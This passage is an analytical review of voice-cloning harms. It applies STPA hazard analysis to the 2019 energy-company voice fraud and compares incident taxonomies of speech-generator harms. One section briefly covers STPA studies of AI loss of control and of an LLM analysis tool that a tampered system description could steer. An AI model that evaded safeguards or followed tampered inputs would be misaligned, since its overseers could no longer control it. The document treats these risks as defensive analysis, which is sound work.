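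The operators had added heat when the reactor was already too hot, and many accident reports would stop there. Leveson asks what the operators knew. Nobody had trained them to start up the plant. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect its hot spots, and the instruments did not show how quickly the temperature was rising. Alarms during startup seemed normal. Everyone, including the designers, believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the test.

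This last detail is probably the most useful for thinking about voices. A safety measure can rest on an assumption that was reasonable when people adopted it, then stop working without any visible fault when the world changes.

Leveson uses the same model to answer Perrow's worry about added controls. Kroll and colleagues side with her, saying that a new control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. A redesign that removes the hazard is best, because it reduces both the risk and the complexity.

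### The energy company's payment

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy company took a call from someone he believed to be his boss, the chief executive of its German parent. The caller told him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). A fraud expert at the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, said the victim had recognised the voice's slight German accent and "melody", according to Gizmodo Australia. ITPro's *Fraudsters use AI voice manipulation to steal £200,000* describes a second call, assuring him he would get the money back, and then a third. Investigators believed the money went on to Mexico and then elsewhere, according to tbtech's *AI deepfake fools CEO into transferring a quarter of a million euros*.

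The evidence that the voice was synthetic is weaker than the headlines suggest. It comes from the insurer, which did not name the companies, and Packet Storm's *Forget email* reports only that the insurer believed the fraudster had used commercially available software. A skilled mimic might have made the same call. The case is still a good starting point because it shows what each part of such a system contributes. The table describes the ordinary purpose of each part and does not quote any contract or manual.

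| Part | What it was there to do | What it apparently did |
|---|---|---|
| Speech generator | Speak in the voice of a person in a recording | Produced a voice that the executive recognised |
| Telephone network | Connect callers and carry sound | Connected the calls and carried the sound |
| Executive | Carry out the parent company's instructions | Carried out what he took to be its instruction |
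| Bank | Carry out payment orders from people entitled to use the account | Carried out an order from such a person |

The executive's row is doubtful because it depends on what his job was. If it was to obey the chief executive of the parent company, he failed, because that man had given no order. If it was to obey a caller who sounded to him like the chief executive, he did it perfectly. Companies presumably mean the first, but they can't enforce it if employees identify callers by voice alone.

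The relevant constraint was that money should leave the company only when someone with authority over it had ordered the payment. The generator had no information about authority, and the network carries calls from strangers and managers alike. The bank could confirm that the executive was entitled to use the account, but not why he was using it. That left the executive to check the order, and his only evidence was the voice. The old safeguard of recognizing the voice was still in place, but it no longer distinguished the boss from other people, much as the old test of the catalyst no longer applied to the new pellets.

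### From losses to constraints

Leveson's method for finding such gaps in advance is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). The payment can illustrate its four steps if the executive is replaced with any employee who makes payments on instructions given by telephone.

An analyst begins by identifying the losses that the people concerned want to avoid. Here the company might lose its money, or it might lose a supplier by failing to pay a genuine bill. The second risk is easy to forget after a fraud.

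The next step is to identify the hazards. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning because it excludes anything the designers cannot influence. A nuclear plant's engineers cannot control the wind, so the wind is part of the environment and the hazard is the release of radioactive material. The payment case has two hazards: a false payment, in which the company sends money that nobody with authority has ordered, and a missed payment, in which it fails to send money that is due.

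Neither description mentions a cloned voice, because Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to name a component or a cause at this stage. An analyst who wrote "the employee believes a cloned voice" would overlook forged emails and human mimics. Leaving out the cloned voice also means that the analysis of the 2019 case holds even if the insurer was wrong about the software.

The analyst derives the safety constraints by restating each hazard as a requirement that rules it out. The company must send money only on the order of someone with authority, and it must send what is due on time. A further constraint is that if a false payment leaves the company, someone must detect it and act while the money can still be recovered. In 2019 the money was moved onward, which suggests that this constraint wasn't enforced either. The constraints don't specify a solution, so the company can meet them with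 call-back rules or anything else that works.

### Drawing the control structure

The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. Authority runs downwards from the parent company's chief executive to the employee, then to the bank and the money. Feedback runs upwards, with the bank telling the employee that it has made the payment and the employee telling the chief executive. An arrow from one controller to the next does not mean that the lower one will obey, or that it always should.

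Drawing the diagram can expose a problem before any further analysis. In this version of the case, the order comes down by telephone, but no information goes back up to the real chief executive until the money has gone, even though he is the one person who could say at once that the order is false.

The diagram is also the part of the method most open to criticism, because the analyst who draws it may leave out what matters. Leveson and Thomas themselves call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", and they recommend including the parts over which the system's designers have some control. That advice is practical, but it makes it easy to draw the convenient boundaries that Kroes and colleagues warn about. A bank's analyst, for example, might begin with the customer's order and never ask who was on the telephone to the customer.

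Even a careful analyst could miss the role of the voice in voice fraud. Leveson and Thomas suggest leaving communication channels out of the first diagram, since at that point it matters only that one controller can reach another, and they expect the analyst to add the details in the last step. In voice fraud, the deception happens in the channel, so an analyst who stopped before that step would have a diagram that shows orders coming only from the boss.

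The method guards against some mistakes. If an analyst finds a dangerous action that fits none of the listed hazards, a hazard is probably missing from the list. If the analyst has labelled a command as feedback, they should still find the same problem in a later step, under the other name. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) adds a formal structure for checking whether the scenarios are complete. However, these checks cover only what is in the diagram, so they can't reveal an actor whom nobody thought to draw.

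Kroll and colleagues accept that STAMP will only ever represent part of a system. They also warn that a more detailed analysis makes people more likely to mistake passing it for being safe. The objection limits what an analysis can prove, but it does not favour testing the model alone, which depends on a much tighter boundary.

### Four ways for an action to be unsafe

In the third step, the analyst asks when each control action in the diagram could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas say there are exactly four possibilities.

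| Type of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not taking the action | The employee does not submit a payment that the real chief executive has ordered | Missed payment |
| Taking the action | The employee submits a payment that nobody with authority has ordered | False payment |
| Taking it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The employee submits a payment before anyone has confirmed the order | False payment |
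| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The bank lifts its hold on a suspicious payment before anyone has reached the chief executive | False payment |

The last type applies only to actions that continue over time. Its example has to come from the bank because a hold on an account has a duration, while a transfer happens at once. The first row helps avoid the easy mistake of requiring employees to ignore all telephone instructions. That rule would prevent some fraud, but it would also cause missed payments, and a company under pressure would soon make exceptions.

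Each entry has to describe the real circumstances, not what the controller believes. "The employee pays when she wrongly thinks the boss has called" is therefore a badly written entry. The payment is unsafe because nobody has ordered it. Her belief is one possible cause, and causes belong in the fourth step.

### Scenarios, and the problem of an enemy

The fourth step is to write scenarios explaining how an unsafe action could happen, or how a safe one could fail to take effect. In the simplest scenario for the false payment, the employee mistakes the caller for her boss because the voice matches her memory. In a second, she has doubts, but her instructions are to obey urgent orders from above. In a third, she has doubts but cannot reach the real chief executive within the hour. A fourth begins after the payment, when a reassuring call delays the alarm. In a fifth, she asks the bank to stop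 the transfer after the money has already moved on. Each scenario points to a different gap, and better voice recognition would close only the first.

Accident theory has mostly dealt with people who are not trying to cause a loss, but in these scenarios someone is. Kroll and colleagues advise analysts to assume that operators act in good faith and make the best judgements they can with the information they have. This is a fair assumption about the employee but not about the caller.

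Leveson replies that STPA finds scenarios with intentional causes as well as accidental ones and treats them alike. Slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, likewise include intentional losses in the definition of safety. The method suits intentional causes because it looks for the worst case without estimating how likely it is. A determined opponent will try to bring about the worst case, and past frequencies are a poor guide to what that opponent will do next. The method also covers dishonest employees, since a payment that nobody ordered is the same unsafe action whether the employee was deceived or took a bribe, although the scenarios behind it differ.

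But a fraudster reacts to the results of his actions, which an analyst misses by treating him as part of the environment, like the wind around a nuclear plant. The 2019 caller acted, waited for a result and acted again, which makes him a controller with his own feedback loop. An analyst can draw that loop and look for ways to cut it, for example by keeping him from learning that his instruction has worked. But the analysis describes the fraudster's methods at one moment, so somebody has to repeat it as the frauds change.

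### What the work costs and what it finds

STPA generates a lot of documentation. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a system of 5 components and 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions, four for each action, and 320 scenarios. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes the method as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. Leveson says that comparisons in other industries have found it cheaper than the standard alternatives. Both claims could be true, since the alternatives are also laborious, but a small company is unlikely to use STPA or the alternatives.

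Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that STPA had found everything the traditional methods found, and more, in every comparison. In a 2026 article, Leveson wrote more cautiously that there have been very few scientific comparisons, many of them with weak methods. The best, in her view, is a study of a gas-removal system at a fertiliser plant. Before the system went into service, an experienced team examined it using HAZOP, a standard technique for identifying deviations from intended operation. The team made 436 recommendations but missed a gap in the automatic controls that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire found the gap with less than half the people and time. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one plant, and Leveson, who reported it, invented STPA.

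### STPA applied to AI systems

Researchers began to apply STPA to advanced AI systems in earnest in 2025. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) examines a published safety argument for an AI system and finds that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) states that even when every component in a control loop operates properly, the state of the system and its surroundings can still produce an unsafe action and a loss.

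A safeguard around the model can itself be the unsafe control action. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* gives the example of software that validates a model's outputs and suppresses correct answers. A test of the model would show that it had answered correctly, but the user would still not get the answer. Similarly, a filter against bomb threats could stop a patient who speaks through a voice clone from reporting a bomb threat.

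*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that the safeguards around an AI system must always match what the model can do. If the model outgrows them, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Testing a new model shows what it can do, but not whether the safeguards have kept up. Applied to speech, the constraint would cover safeguards that no developer controls, such as an employee's ability to hear that a voice is fake. A vendor can improve a voice clone overnight, and nobody is responsible for telling every accounts department that fakes have become harder to detect.

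Because STPA takes so much effort, researchers have also handed some of the work to large language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool. The hazards it identifies include unlogged calls to the model, two documents silently attributed to different versions of the model, and a report emailed with validation errors unresolved. A tampered description of the system could also steer the whole analysis. These hazards arise in the software around the model, so testing the model more thoroughly would not reveal them.

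These examples are evidence that the method finds plausible hazards beyond the model. They are weaker evidence of how much harm those hazards cause, because an analyst can describe a scenario that never happens. None of the examples involves a cloned voice. The main lesson that applies to speech is to ask what must be true of the other parts of the system for a safeguard to work.

### Lessons that organisations did not learn

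STPA can show that nobody enforces a constraint, but a company may know this and do nothing. Kroll and colleagues mostly examine why. Their title puts "AUC" in place of "Speed" in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book criticising carmakers for blaming crashes on drivers. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model separates one category from another. Kroll and colleagues argue that no score makes a harmful system safe. They draw six lessons from earlier disasters and find the same habits in AI development.

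| Lesson | Earlier case | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations perceive risk poorly | Challenger: NASA lost sight of the safe temperature range | Developers treat benchmark scores as safety |
| Incentives work against safety | Boeing 737 MAX: business pressure suppressed safety work | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Constant rush uses up safety margins | USS Scorpion: the Navy cut short the submarine's overhaul | Companies treat development as a race |
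| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a worrying stress test | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl: parts interacted dangerously while working as designed | Developers rely on filters and guard models |
| Blame moves to the operator | Uber's automated car: prosecutors charged the safety driver | Companies put a "human in the loop" and disclaim the harm |

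The Boeing case most closely resembles judging a speech generator by itself. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Boeing had used evidence from one system to argue that a part was safe in another. A vendor does much the same if it cites a voice clone's good record in audiobooks as a reason not to worry about telephone calls.

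The Uber case resembles the energy company's. In 2018 the car's automated system failed to recognise a cyclist, and the safety driver, who was supposed to step in, did not. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs an impact. An employee who pays a fraudster could easily become one.

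The disasters vary in how well they show that harm can arise when every part works. A rubber seal failed on Challenger, so that case shows an organisation ignoring a weak part. Chernobyl is a better example, though Kroll and colleagues also say that the Soviet nuclear industry ignored design flaws, so the parts worked as intended but were not well designed. Rushed schedules and unwelcome news are also common in organisations that never have a disaster, so anyone who starts from disasters will find them.

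Kroll and colleagues cite Perrow with approval, but their view is also in some tension with his. He emphasised interactions that nobody foresaw, while they argue that people usually knew about the danger and failed to act. Which view fits a case of voice fraud better depends on when it happened. The British executive in March 2019 had little reason to suspect that software could imitate his boss, but a company that still releases money because a voice sounds familiar has had years of warning.

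## Pathways to harm in recorded incidents

Hutiri and colleagues started from harms that journalists had already reported, whereas an STPA analyst imagines a loss and works back to its possible causes. They searched the OECD AI Incidents Monitor, the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC (a similar catalogue) and an internal database for events between 2019 and 2023, and kept the 35 in which they could trace a harm to a speech generator.

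Hutiri and colleagues first labelled each incident with harms from existing lists and noted the main people involved. The lists were hard to combine, and they covered types of harm but not who had caused or suffered them. The researchers therefore borrowed the idea of pathways from environmental risk assessment, citing a 2022 paper on using gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes. "Pathway" originally meant a causal chain, but they use it more loosely for the interactions between a responsible entity, a speech generator, an affected entity and a specific harm. They drafted a framework on this basis, relabelled the incidents, changed whatever fitted badly and repeated the process several times.

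This is a reasonable way to find categories that suit the material. But the researchers can't also use these incidents to test the framework, because they kept adjusting it until the incidents fitted. A proper test would need new incidents and coders who had not helped to write the categories. Hutiri and colleagues also don't report how often two people coding the same incident agreed.

### Exposure and intent

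In the framework, affected entities can be exposed to harm in four ways. One incident can expose several people in different ways, so the counts below, taken from the published coding, add up to more than the 35 incidents.

| Exposure | What it means | Types of harm | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of | The system copies a person's voice or puts words in their mouth | Own voice taken; compelled to speak | 32 |
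| Interacts with | A person hears or talks to the synthetic voice | Impacted; deceived | 19 |
| Suffers due to | A person or group loses something, whether or not they ever hear the voice | Economic, cultural, physical and social harms; harm to reputation or mind | 33 |
| Excluded from | The system represents a person badly or not at all | Stereotyping; erasure; homogenisation | 0 |

The entities responsible for harm are either creators, who put resources into training a system, or deployers, who use an existing one. Either can intend harm or cause it while pursuing another goal.

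| | Intended harm | Did not intend harm |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | 0 | 13, for profit or entertainment |
| Deployers | 15, for fraud, lawlessness, trolling, electoral sway or polarisation | 7, to entertain, tell a story or add a product feature |

The zero suggests that people who want to do harm don't need to build a speech generator. The evidence is thin, though, because in 11 of the 15 incidents with harmful intent, the responsible entity was anonymous, so nobody could check what software they had used or whether they had trained it themselves.

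Intent is also hard to code from a news report. New York's mayor promoted local events with audio deepfake robocalls in languages he doesn't speak, and some residents felt misled. Hutiri and colleagues classify this as deployment to harm, with electoral sway as the motive. For the videos in which murdered children describe their own deaths, they record harm without intent, with narration as the motive. Each decision is defensible, but it is odd to class the mayor as malicious and not the makers of the videos.

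The line between creators and deployers is similarly hard to draw. A TikTok user who cloned the influencer Andrew Tate's voice and posted self-help videos is listed as a creator, although he may only have used somebody else's tool.

### One incident coded in full

Incident 26 shows how to code an incident with the framework. Fraudsters phoned older people in Newfoundland, Canada, used generated voices to pose as their grandchildren who had just had an accident, and asked for money.

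| Question | Coding |
|---|---|
| Who is the subject of the speech generator? | The grandchild, whose own voice the fraudsters took |
| Who interacts with it? | The older relative, whom it deceives |
| Who suffers due to it? | The same relative, through economic harm and harm to mind |
| Whom does it exclude? | Nobody |
| Who is responsible, and why? | Anonymous deployers who intended harm, with the motive of fraud |
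| What are the specific harms? | Impersonation, identity theft, financial loss and psychological distress |

The most useful distinction here is between the grandchild and the grandparent. Both could call themselves victims of voice cloning, but the grandchild has lost control of their voice and may not know about the call, while the grandparent has lost money and still controls her own voice. A list of harms alone would not show that they fell on different people.

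Three of the labels for specific harms sound alike. Impersonation means pretending to be a particular person, for fraud or for fun. Identity theft means copying someone's likeness to gain from a crime. Identity hijack means taking a likeness for commercial gain without caring whose it is, as when a company wants any pleasant female voice with a North American accent. The Newfoundland fraud involves impersonation and identity theft but not identity hijack, because it works only if the voice is that of a particular grandchild.

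The framework by Hutiri and colleagues records who harmed whom and why, but not how a telephone call led to a payment. It has no place for the telephone company, the vendor of the voice software or whoever handled the payment. The speech generator is the only technical subsystem it includes, which is somewhat narrower than their claim about sociotechnical systems would suggest. They do name some facilitators when they describe patterns in prose, and they recommend more research on mediating factors.

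The coding can also fail to distinguish between the people it does include. For the British energy company's payment, it uses the label "employee" for both the boss whose voice the fraudster supposedly copied and the executive who believed it, so anyone reading only that row would think they were the same man.

### The five patterns

Hutiri and colleagues next looked for incidents with similar actors, motives and harms, and described five patterns.

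| Pattern | Who acts | Affected people | Harm | Facilitators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice actors (5 incidents) | Companies seeking profit | Actors, as subjects and as people who suffer | Lost income; use of a voice without informed consent | Companies that pass recordings or clones to one another |
| Revived dead people (4) | Anonymous posters, a broadcaster and Amazon | The dead, as subjects; relatives and audiences who hear them | Loss of control over one's identity; distress to relatives | None named |
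| Consumer fraud (2) | Journalists, standing in for fraudsters | Customers, as subjects and as people who would suffer | Possible loss of money | Vendors that sell cloning without adequate safeguards |
| Faked politicians (3) | Anonymous deployers | Politicians, as subjects; citizens who hear the fakes | Damaged reputations; distrust; manipulation of opinion | Messaging and social media platforms |
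| Swatting (1) | Anonymous deployers and, in part, the police | Police, whom the voice deceives; victims and citizens, who suffer | Physical harm, distress and abuse of public services | None named |

In these incidents, the voice actor often had no dealings with the company that eventually used the recording. Greg Marston signed a contract in 2005 and later found other businesses selling a clone of his voice that they had bought from IBM. Beverly Standing recorded for a professional association, which passed her voice to TikTok. Mike Cooper and Remie Clarke signed contracts in 2016 and 2020, respectively, and both say they didn't know they were permitting unlimited AI use.

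Hutiri and colleagues assign the same six specific harms, including deception and collusion, to all five of these incidents, which suggests that they coded them as a group. This may overlook differences between the incidents. A company could hardly have deceived Marston in 2005 about a kind of cloning that did not yet exist, although it could have told him later what it was doing with his voice. The charge of deception is easier to make about a contract from 2020.

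The incidents that recreate the voices of dead people form a looser group. A South Korean broadcaster made a show in which the cloned voice of the late musician Kim Kwang-seok sang new songs. Somebody recreated the voice of the actor Robin Williams, to his daughter's dismay. Amazon announced a plan to let its voice assistant speak in the voice of a customer's dead relative. The children's videos also belong to this group. Hutiri and colleagues coded all of these incidents as involving no intent to harm.

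Hutiri and colleagues count each case as a violation of the dead person's right to self-determination, which assumes that the dead can be harmed. Philosophers have long debated that assumption. Someone who rejects it could still count the distress of the Williams family and the children's relatives as harm, but would have to exclude the Korean show, because they record no further harm to its audience.

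Consumer fraud is the weakest pattern. Its two incidents are the journalists' demonstrations, in which an Australian got into their own government account and another reporter fooled the voice logins of banks in Europe and the United States. Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that no harm occurred. But their coding lists identity theft and financial loss, with an individual who used a speech generator to commit fraud, which taken literally makes each journalist both the perpetrator and the victim.

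Five incidents of attempted or completed fraud fit none of the patterns: the energy company's payment, a $35 million fraud on a Japanese company's branch manager in Hong Kong, two sets of calls to grandparents and a false kidnapping. In each, an anonymous deployer deceived someone with a familiar voice to get money. These incidents form an obvious pattern, with much better support than the two demonstrations.

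Hutiri and colleagues conclude that specific harms depend partly on what the responsible entity was trying to do, but the fake recordings of politicians raise doubt about the role of motive. The researchers' pattern includes recordings of the US president insulting transgender people, a Slovak party leader discussing how to rig an election and the Mayor of London asking to move Armistice Day. It excludes a fake of Japan's leader making vulgar remarks because an individual made it for entertainment.

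The Japanese and American fakes nevertheless share four specific harms: impersonation, toxic content, defamation and erosion of trust in public information. The American one adds only "influence operations", which by definition includes an attempt to manipulate the public. Apart from that harm, which is defined partly by motive, motive makes little difference to the harms in this pair. Motive may still matter a great deal for blame and for predicting what the person will do next.

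Hutiri and colleagues also ask whether speech generators create the harms in each pattern or make existing ones worse. They say that voice cloning creates new harms for actors and politicians, worsens consumer fraud and swatting, and does both in the case of the dead. The claim about politicians seems too strong, since people could already fake a speech with a good mimic, and voice cloning has removed the need to find one.

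### What 35 incidents can support

The five patterns cover 15 of the 35 incidents. The other 20 include the frauds, several songs with the cloned voices of famous singers, and recordings in which trolls made voice actors' cloned voices read out the actors' home addresses. The patterns are therefore examples of what the framework can describe, not a survey of the harms that speech generators cause.

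The rows also don't show how common each kind of harm is, so percentages calculated from them would mean very little. One row covers eight separate frauds in Newfoundland, another a wave of swatting across the United States, and a third the loss of work among voice actors throughout Latin America. Amazon's row records emotional harm from a product that was only planned. The table places a couple from Regina in the United States instead of Canada, and it lists a financial loss for them although they only came close to losing $9,400.

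The databases have the same problem because they depend largely on news reports. Editors prefer famous victims and lose interest in a method once it becomes routine. The OECD monitor has shown a sharp rise in incidents involving voices since March 2023. Some of that rise probably reflects more fraud and some more reporting, but the monitor cannot separate them. Calculating a rate of harm would also require a count of all the calls, videos and recordings that people made with speech generators in the same years, and no such count exists.

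The coding also doesn't record doubt about whether a synthetic voice was used. The newspaper story behind the Regina row calls the case a "possible" AI voice scam, and the evidence for a synthetic voice in the energy company's case comes from an insurer. Both rows look as certain as those in which a company openly sold a voice clone.

Near misses might be more informative than completed frauds, since something or someone stopped them. Knowing why the Regina couple kept their money would help people trying to protect others, but the framework has nowhere to record the reason.

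The incidents still support a modest version of the 2024 claim. A single list of model outputs would put Kim Kwang-seok's songs, the grandchild's plea and Marston's commercial clone in nearly the same category, because all three are good copies of a particular person's voice. The coding shows that the cases differed in who acted, who suffered and what they lost. This is good evidence that the surroundings affect which harm follows. But Hutiri and colleagues had no cases that differed only in the model, so we can't tell from the incidents how much harm a better or worse model would have done in the same surroundings.

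### A larger collection

Two years later, Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) drew on much more material in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*. They ran a keyword search of the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and the records of the US Federal Trade Commission and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The search found 734 incidents, and the researchers kept 569 after reading them. They added 2,221 Reddit posts and comments and 1,067 reports that they collected directly from the public.

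Two researchers independently coded a fifth of each collection, reaching a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then divided the rest between them. The resulting taxonomy has 82 specific risks in 22 groups under six headings, which range from privacy and cybersecurity to labour rights and psychological harm.

The large numbers need careful interpretation. The 1,067 reports came from 187 people, nearly six each, and include suspected and feared harms as well as actual ones. One YouTuber, for example, reported a worry that their voice might be misused in the future. More than half of the participants were voice actors. The numbers of victims by group add up to 558, which is 11 fewer than the number of incidents, and the difference is not explained.

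The speech generator's role is also unclear in some examples. In one, criminals posed as Chinese police, made students in the United States submit to constant video and audio monitoring, and extorted money from them. Sharma and colleagues cite this case as an example of impersonation with synthetic voices, but none of the four stages they describe involves a synthetic voice.

They also describe six pathways, this time as sequences of steps.

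| V.O.I.C.E. pathway | Steps | Relation to the five patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Direct impersonation | Obtain a recording, clone the voice, add convincing details, deliver the message, do harm before anyone checks | Covers faked politicians, and also the family and business frauds that the patterns omit |
| Training data exploitation | Record a voice for one purpose, train a model on it, sell the model, replace the speaker | Matches the cloned voice actors and adds children |
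| Platform amplification | Post a fake, let algorithms spread it, check it too late, leave copies online after removal | Matches the faked politicians and makes the platform part of the pathway |
| Biometric bypass | Fool a voice login, gain wider access, steal data or install ransomware | Extends consumer fraud to companies |
| Consent erosion | Start with fan tributes, move to commercial use, stop asking permission | New |
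| Combination with personal data | Join a cloned voice to a name, face or address | New as a pathway, though trolls do this in one of the 35 incidents |

The order of steps is an improvement because it restores the original meaning of a pathway and includes conditions that Hutiri and colleagues mention only in passing, such as a login that requires only a voice or a platform that accepts uploads without disclosure. It is also consistent with their main point, since most of the steps depend on something other than the quality of the clone.

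Each sequence is a composite. The examples for one step usually come from different events than the examples for the next, so the pathway shows how a harm could develop, not that any one case went all the way. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy does not quantify severity, prevalence or causal mechanisms. The erosion of consent is the most speculative pathway because it is a claim about changing norms. Showing that a fan's tribute made later commercial use more acceptable would require following attitudes over time.

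In the larger collection, the general public is the biggest group of victims, with 235 incidents, compared with 150 for high-profile people, 112 for celebrities and 61 for voice actors. In Hutiri and colleagues' set, by contrast, the copied voice belonged to a living public figure, politician or performer in 21 incidents, and to a customer, employee, child or grandchild in only seven. The two sets are counted differently, but complaints to the authorities probably bring in ordinary people whom newspapers ignore.

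Somebody with hundreds of hours of speech online is an easier target for voice cloning, and Sharma and colleagues think the danger grows with the amount of audio available. But they also describe scam calls made only to record the victim's voice for a later fraud, so answering the phone can expose the voice of someone who has posted no audio online.

The actors are also more varied in Sharma and colleagues' collection than in Hutiri and colleagues' set, where people who use a speech generator to do harm are nearly always anonymous strangers. Sharma and colleagues include a case at a Maryland high school, where police arrested the athletic director, alleging that he had cloned the principal's voice to fake racist and antisemitic remarks. An insider like this knows whom the audience will believe and what would hurt most. The collection also includes a report by the security company Kaspersky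 on an underground market where high-quality fakes cost between $300 and $20,000 a minute, so the person who uses a fake may not be the one who made it.

One addition, which researchers call the liar's dividend, does not fit Hutiri and colleagues' framework well. It is the advantage people gain when they can dismiss a genuine recording by claiming that it is fake. Several participants said that they now distrust most recordings they hear. When someone dismisses a genuine recording, there may be no synthetic voice involved, and so no deployer or subject. The harm comes from people knowing that synthetic voices exist. Hutiri and colleagues could record it as an erosion of trust in public information, but they would have trouble naming a responsible entity.

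The agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it appears from the numbers, because both use the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database and so include some of the same events. The direct reports and the complaints to government are more independent evidence.

### Voice actors in their own words

News reports of cloned actors usually begin when an actor finds the clone. *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (Sharma, Zhou and Berisha, 2025) covers what happens earlier, based on interviews of about an hour each with 20 professional voice actors in the United States. It follows their work from finding a job, through the audition and the contract, to handing over the files.

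The audition was one of the riskiest stages. Actors send free samples to clients they may never have met, often after signing a confidentiality agreement that protects only the client. According to the study's table of incidents, five of the 20 actors heard their audition recordings in finished work they hadn't been hired for. Many treat a request for an unusually long sample as a sign that somebody is collecting voices. One interviewee thought 60 seconds was plenty for an audiobook audition, while an actor quoted in the V.O.I.C.E. study gave the same limit for everything except audiobooks. Some had tried inserting beeps to make a sample unusable for cloning, but most feared this would also ruin their chance of getting the job.

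This confirms and extends the pattern of cloned voice actors that Hutiri and colleagues describe. Their cases involve people who signed a bad contract, but an auditioning actor may lose control of a recording before there is any contract. Long contracts also remain a risk. The actor who was the original male voice of a well-known assistant signed away his recordings for any technology "now known or unknown", and friends later asked him whether he had made a hotel advertisement in Berlin. Another actor found that an exhibit to an audiobook contract allowed cloning, and that only the publisher had seen and signed the exhibit.

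A third case is closer to the accidents in which each part seems to do its job. An actor asked for a clause against AI in a video game contract, and the client agreed. But nobody made sure the developers saw the clause, and they synthesised the actor's voice.

The interviews also contradict the 2024 coding on whether cloning harms voice actors' reputations. Hutiri and colleagues describe this cloning as identity hijack, in which companies want certain qualities of a voice and do not care whose it is. They record economic harm but no harm to reputation. But fans and relatives recognise voices. Actors who were interviewed described game modifications in which players used AI to make the actors' characters perform in pornography, and one actor heard what sounded like her own voice in a political advertisement she had never recorded. Such actors can suffer personally even if the person who took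 the voice had no interest in them.

Actors also worried that others would hold them responsible for what a clone said. This is why "accountability" appears in the study's title, which adds privacy, reputation and accountability to the older demand for consent, credit and compensation. Sharma and colleagues present these six concerns as a way to examine how a risk to an actor develops over years, as recordings pass from one company to another.

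The study is more useful for identifying risks than for counting them. Its table has 16 scenarios, but only about ten are distinct, because several repeat the same case under a new heading. One of these is a fear of scam calls, not something that happened to an interviewee. The study is also inconsistent in places. For example, the actor who voiced the assistant said in his interview that he renegotiated for better pay, but the table lists his attempt as a failure. Two of the three researchers also worked on the V.O.I.C.E. taxonomy, whose participants were recruited through the National Association of Voice Actors, so the later reports are not a fully independent check on the interviews.

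### People whom speech generators leave out

Neither collection of incidents contains much evidence about exclusion. Hutiri and colleagues found no cases but kept the category because they expected some in the future. They give the example of people with speech impediments, who might benefit greatly from speech generators but find that the products do not work for them. None of the 22 risk groups in the V.O.I.C.E. taxonomy concerns exclusion. Its researchers searched for incidents using words such as "clone" and "deepfake", which would be unlikely to find a complaint that a synthetic voice had the wrong accent.

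*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 articles and frameworks and sorts the harms found in them into five themes.

| Theme | What happens |
|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces the low standing of a social group |
| Allocative | A group misses out on opportunities, resources or information |
| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups than for others |
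| Interpersonal | A system damages relationships or the people in them |
| Social system | A system harms society at large |

At least the first three cover people whom a speech generator represents or serves badly. Shelby and colleagues also put more weight on power. They trace harms to how technical components interact with social inequality, and note that marginalised communities suffer disproportionately. Hutiri and colleagues recorded what each party did and intended, but not how much money, legal help or influence each had.

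Hutiri and colleagues say that the Shelby taxonomy lacks harms for the subjects of AI, the people whose voices or likenesses a system uses. This gap is unsurprising because the taxonomy does not focus on generative systems. A program that scores loan applications, for example, can treat an applicant unfairly, but it does not imitate the applicant's voice. Hutiri and colleagues' claim is slightly too broad, since their own comparison matches a few of Shelby and colleagues' harms to that category, including loss of autonomy and data collection without consent. The comparison shows no match for copyright theft, identity hijack or coercion.

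Direct evidence of exclusion from speech generation has since appeared. In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Gleason and Kaur (2025) used surveys and interviews to evaluate two commercial services, Speechify and ElevenLabs, on five regional accents of English. They found that technical performance differed between the accents, and cautiously concluded that such services may reinforce discrimination against people who speak in less favoured ways. Customers whose voice clones have the wrong accent have no crime to report to the FBI, and newspapers probably won't cover their cases.

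## How much depends on the model

The recorded incidents can't isolate the speech generator's effect, but argument can take the question part of the way. The case against judging a generator by itself runs like this:

1. The same model does harm in some settings and not in others.
2. So nobody can predict harm from the model alone.
3. So examining and changing the model alone is not enough to prevent harm.

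For voice cloning, the starting point is hard to dispute, since the same clone can be used to narrate its owner's podcast or to fool her grandmother. But the two conclusions introduced by "so" need more support than the list gives them.

### What a model cannot know

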